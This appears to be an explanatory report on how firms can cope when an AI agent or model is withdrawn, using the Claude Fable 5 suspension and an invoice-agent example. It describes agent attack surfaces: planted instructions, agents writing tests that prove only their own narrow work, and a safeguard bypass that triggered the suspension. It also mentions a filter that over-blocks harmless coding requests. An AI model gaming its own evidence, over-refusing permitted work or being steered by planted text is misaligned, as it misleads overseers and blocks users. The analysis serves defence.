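Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that gaps in an organisation's understanding of its systems are an attack surface. Nobody has ever fully understood a large computer system, and people have always relied on colleagues and suppliers to understand parts of it. But a colleague can answer questions, bears responsibility for mistakes, and often admits to being unsure. Agents produce work faster than people can review it, and their explanations sound about equally confident whether or not they are well founded.

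Dykstra describes four targets for an attacker: how the agent interprets its goal, the evidence it produces, the authority it holds, and what its supervisors understand. Three of these correspond closely to prompt injection, excess privilege and weak oversight. Evidence needs separate attention because an agent often supplies the proof of its own work. If a coding agent repairs a flaw and then writes tests that pass, the tests show only that the code works in the cases they cover. An attacker can exploit flaws in the cases they leave out.

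Dykstra's remedy is to record the limits of what people understand, under six conditions. The same records would help a clerk who had to take over from the invoice agent, though the paper doesn't discuss outages.

| Condition | What the clerk would have |
|---|---|
| Stated scope and assumptions | A note that the agent checks prices but not deliveries, and assumes the supplier list is correct |
| Evidence people can inspect | The invoice, order and contract behind each payment, as well as the agent's summary |
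| Assigned responsibility | A named person who answers for each type of payment |
| Visible unknowns | A list of invoices the agent couldn't verify |
| Ability to act | A login and instructions for stopping a payment |
| Upkeep | The date someone last checked these records, and any change of model since |

Dykstra also proposes a way to test whether such records stay current. An auditor makes a change, such as updating a software component, and times how long the organisation takes to recognise that its earlier checks no longer apply.

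The argument is plausible but untested. Dykstra reports no experiments and leaves open how to measure whether an organisation meets the conditions. Keeping the records would take time. An attacker could also falsify them, so Dykstra wants a process outside the agent's control to check the evidence.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A company with practised staff and good records can still lose its model without warning. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

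The State of AI, a news site, reports that when Anthropic's Fable 5 became unavailable, sessions under way failed and new requests went to a weaker model. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, so customers could switch to them. Gartner, a research firm, notes that Fable 5 had been live for only three days, which limited the immediate impact. The episode is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a company lost a model it had relied on for a year.

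The loss of Fable 5 shows that buying the same model through several suppliers is a weak backup. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services lost access too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave 1 July as the return date for Anthropic's own products, but promised to restore access on the cloud services only "as quickly as possible".

The model also came back with a new safety filter that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the filter blocks a request, it notifies the user and then passes the request to Opus 4.8. An agent that worked well on 11 June might therefore have behaved differently on 2 July, even though its owner had changed nothing.

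The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that the technique exposed no unique capability. If Anthropic is right, a fairly minor finding was enough to take a model away from all its users. A hostile government or a competitor could look for such a bypass to get a model withdrawn, though nothing suggests anyone did so here. Anthropic is drafting a common severity scale for such findings with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and this might make a similar withdrawal less likely.

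### How losing an agent differs from losing a script

Conventional software also fails, and many companies rent it from the same few suppliers. If the old invoice script had broken after its programmer left, the building-supplies company might have struggled to replace it. But the script's code contained every step it took. Another programmer could have read it, or restored an old copy that would have treated each invoice exactly as before. A clerk could have followed the same steps by hand, though more slowly.

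An agent that handles invoices makes judgements that no document records in full. Over a year, it may have accepted late paperwork from one supplier and queried it from another, based on old emails and its own notes. A clerk who takes over can see which invoices the agent paid, but may have only the agent's own explanation of why.

A replacement model will also handle some cases differently. When a script fails, it usually stops and people notice, but if the software switches the invoice agent to another model, the agent keeps paying invoices and the clerk may not realise that anything has changed. The company's earlier security tests no longer apply, because models differ greatly in how well they resist planted instructions. An attacker who knew how to fool the backup model would have a reason to disable the main one.

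Another provider's model may be able to follow an agent's plain-language instructions within hours, whereas moving a script to a different system can mean rewriting it. This helps only if the company has already connected the second model to its tools and tested it on real invoices.

### Preparing to work without the agents

The building-supplies company's simplest fallback is to keep its old script. If the script could pay two-thirds of the 190 invoices that arrive during a 19-day outage, about 63 would be left. A practised clerk who took 20 minutes per invoice could clear those in the time available, and one who took 30 minutes would come close. The irregular invoices would probably take longer than average, so the company should also decide in advance which suppliers to pay first.

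A second model from a different provider protects a company if it loses the first, and a model on the company's own machines protects it if any provider withdraws service. Hugging Face switched to a model on its own machines in July, after commercial providers blocked its analysis of the attack. This is one of the few documented cases of a fallback working during a security incident, though the staff who used it were AI specialists.

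Organisations should run drills with the agent switched off, because people can look more capable than they are when they work with AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a study using logic puzzles in which participants' results with AI overstated how well they did afterwards without it. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

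*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Its results suggest that tests that ban AI can distinguish people who used it alongside practice from those who used it instead of practising. Unaided drills could therefore reveal that a clerk's skills have faded, but neither study shows that occasional drills prevent that loss.

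Ten randomly chosen invoices a month, at 20 minutes each, would take the clerk a little over three hours. By recording the time and errors, the company could replace the invented figures above with real ones. It could also run a few of the same invoices through the backup model.

Staged autonomy means giving an agent more authority in steps. The invoice agent might begin by drafting payments, then make small ones to established suppliers, and later larger ones. Dykstra also wants an agent to have less authority when the evidence supporting that authority weakens. If the provider changed the model, the invoice agent would go back to drafting until it passed the company's tests again.

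Dykstra reports no trial of this approach. Sending the agent back to drafting gives the clerk hundreds of payments to approve at short notice, when people are most likely to approve without reading. The company could avoid this by giving the agent more authority only after a drill shows that staff could handle the extra work themselves for two or three weeks.
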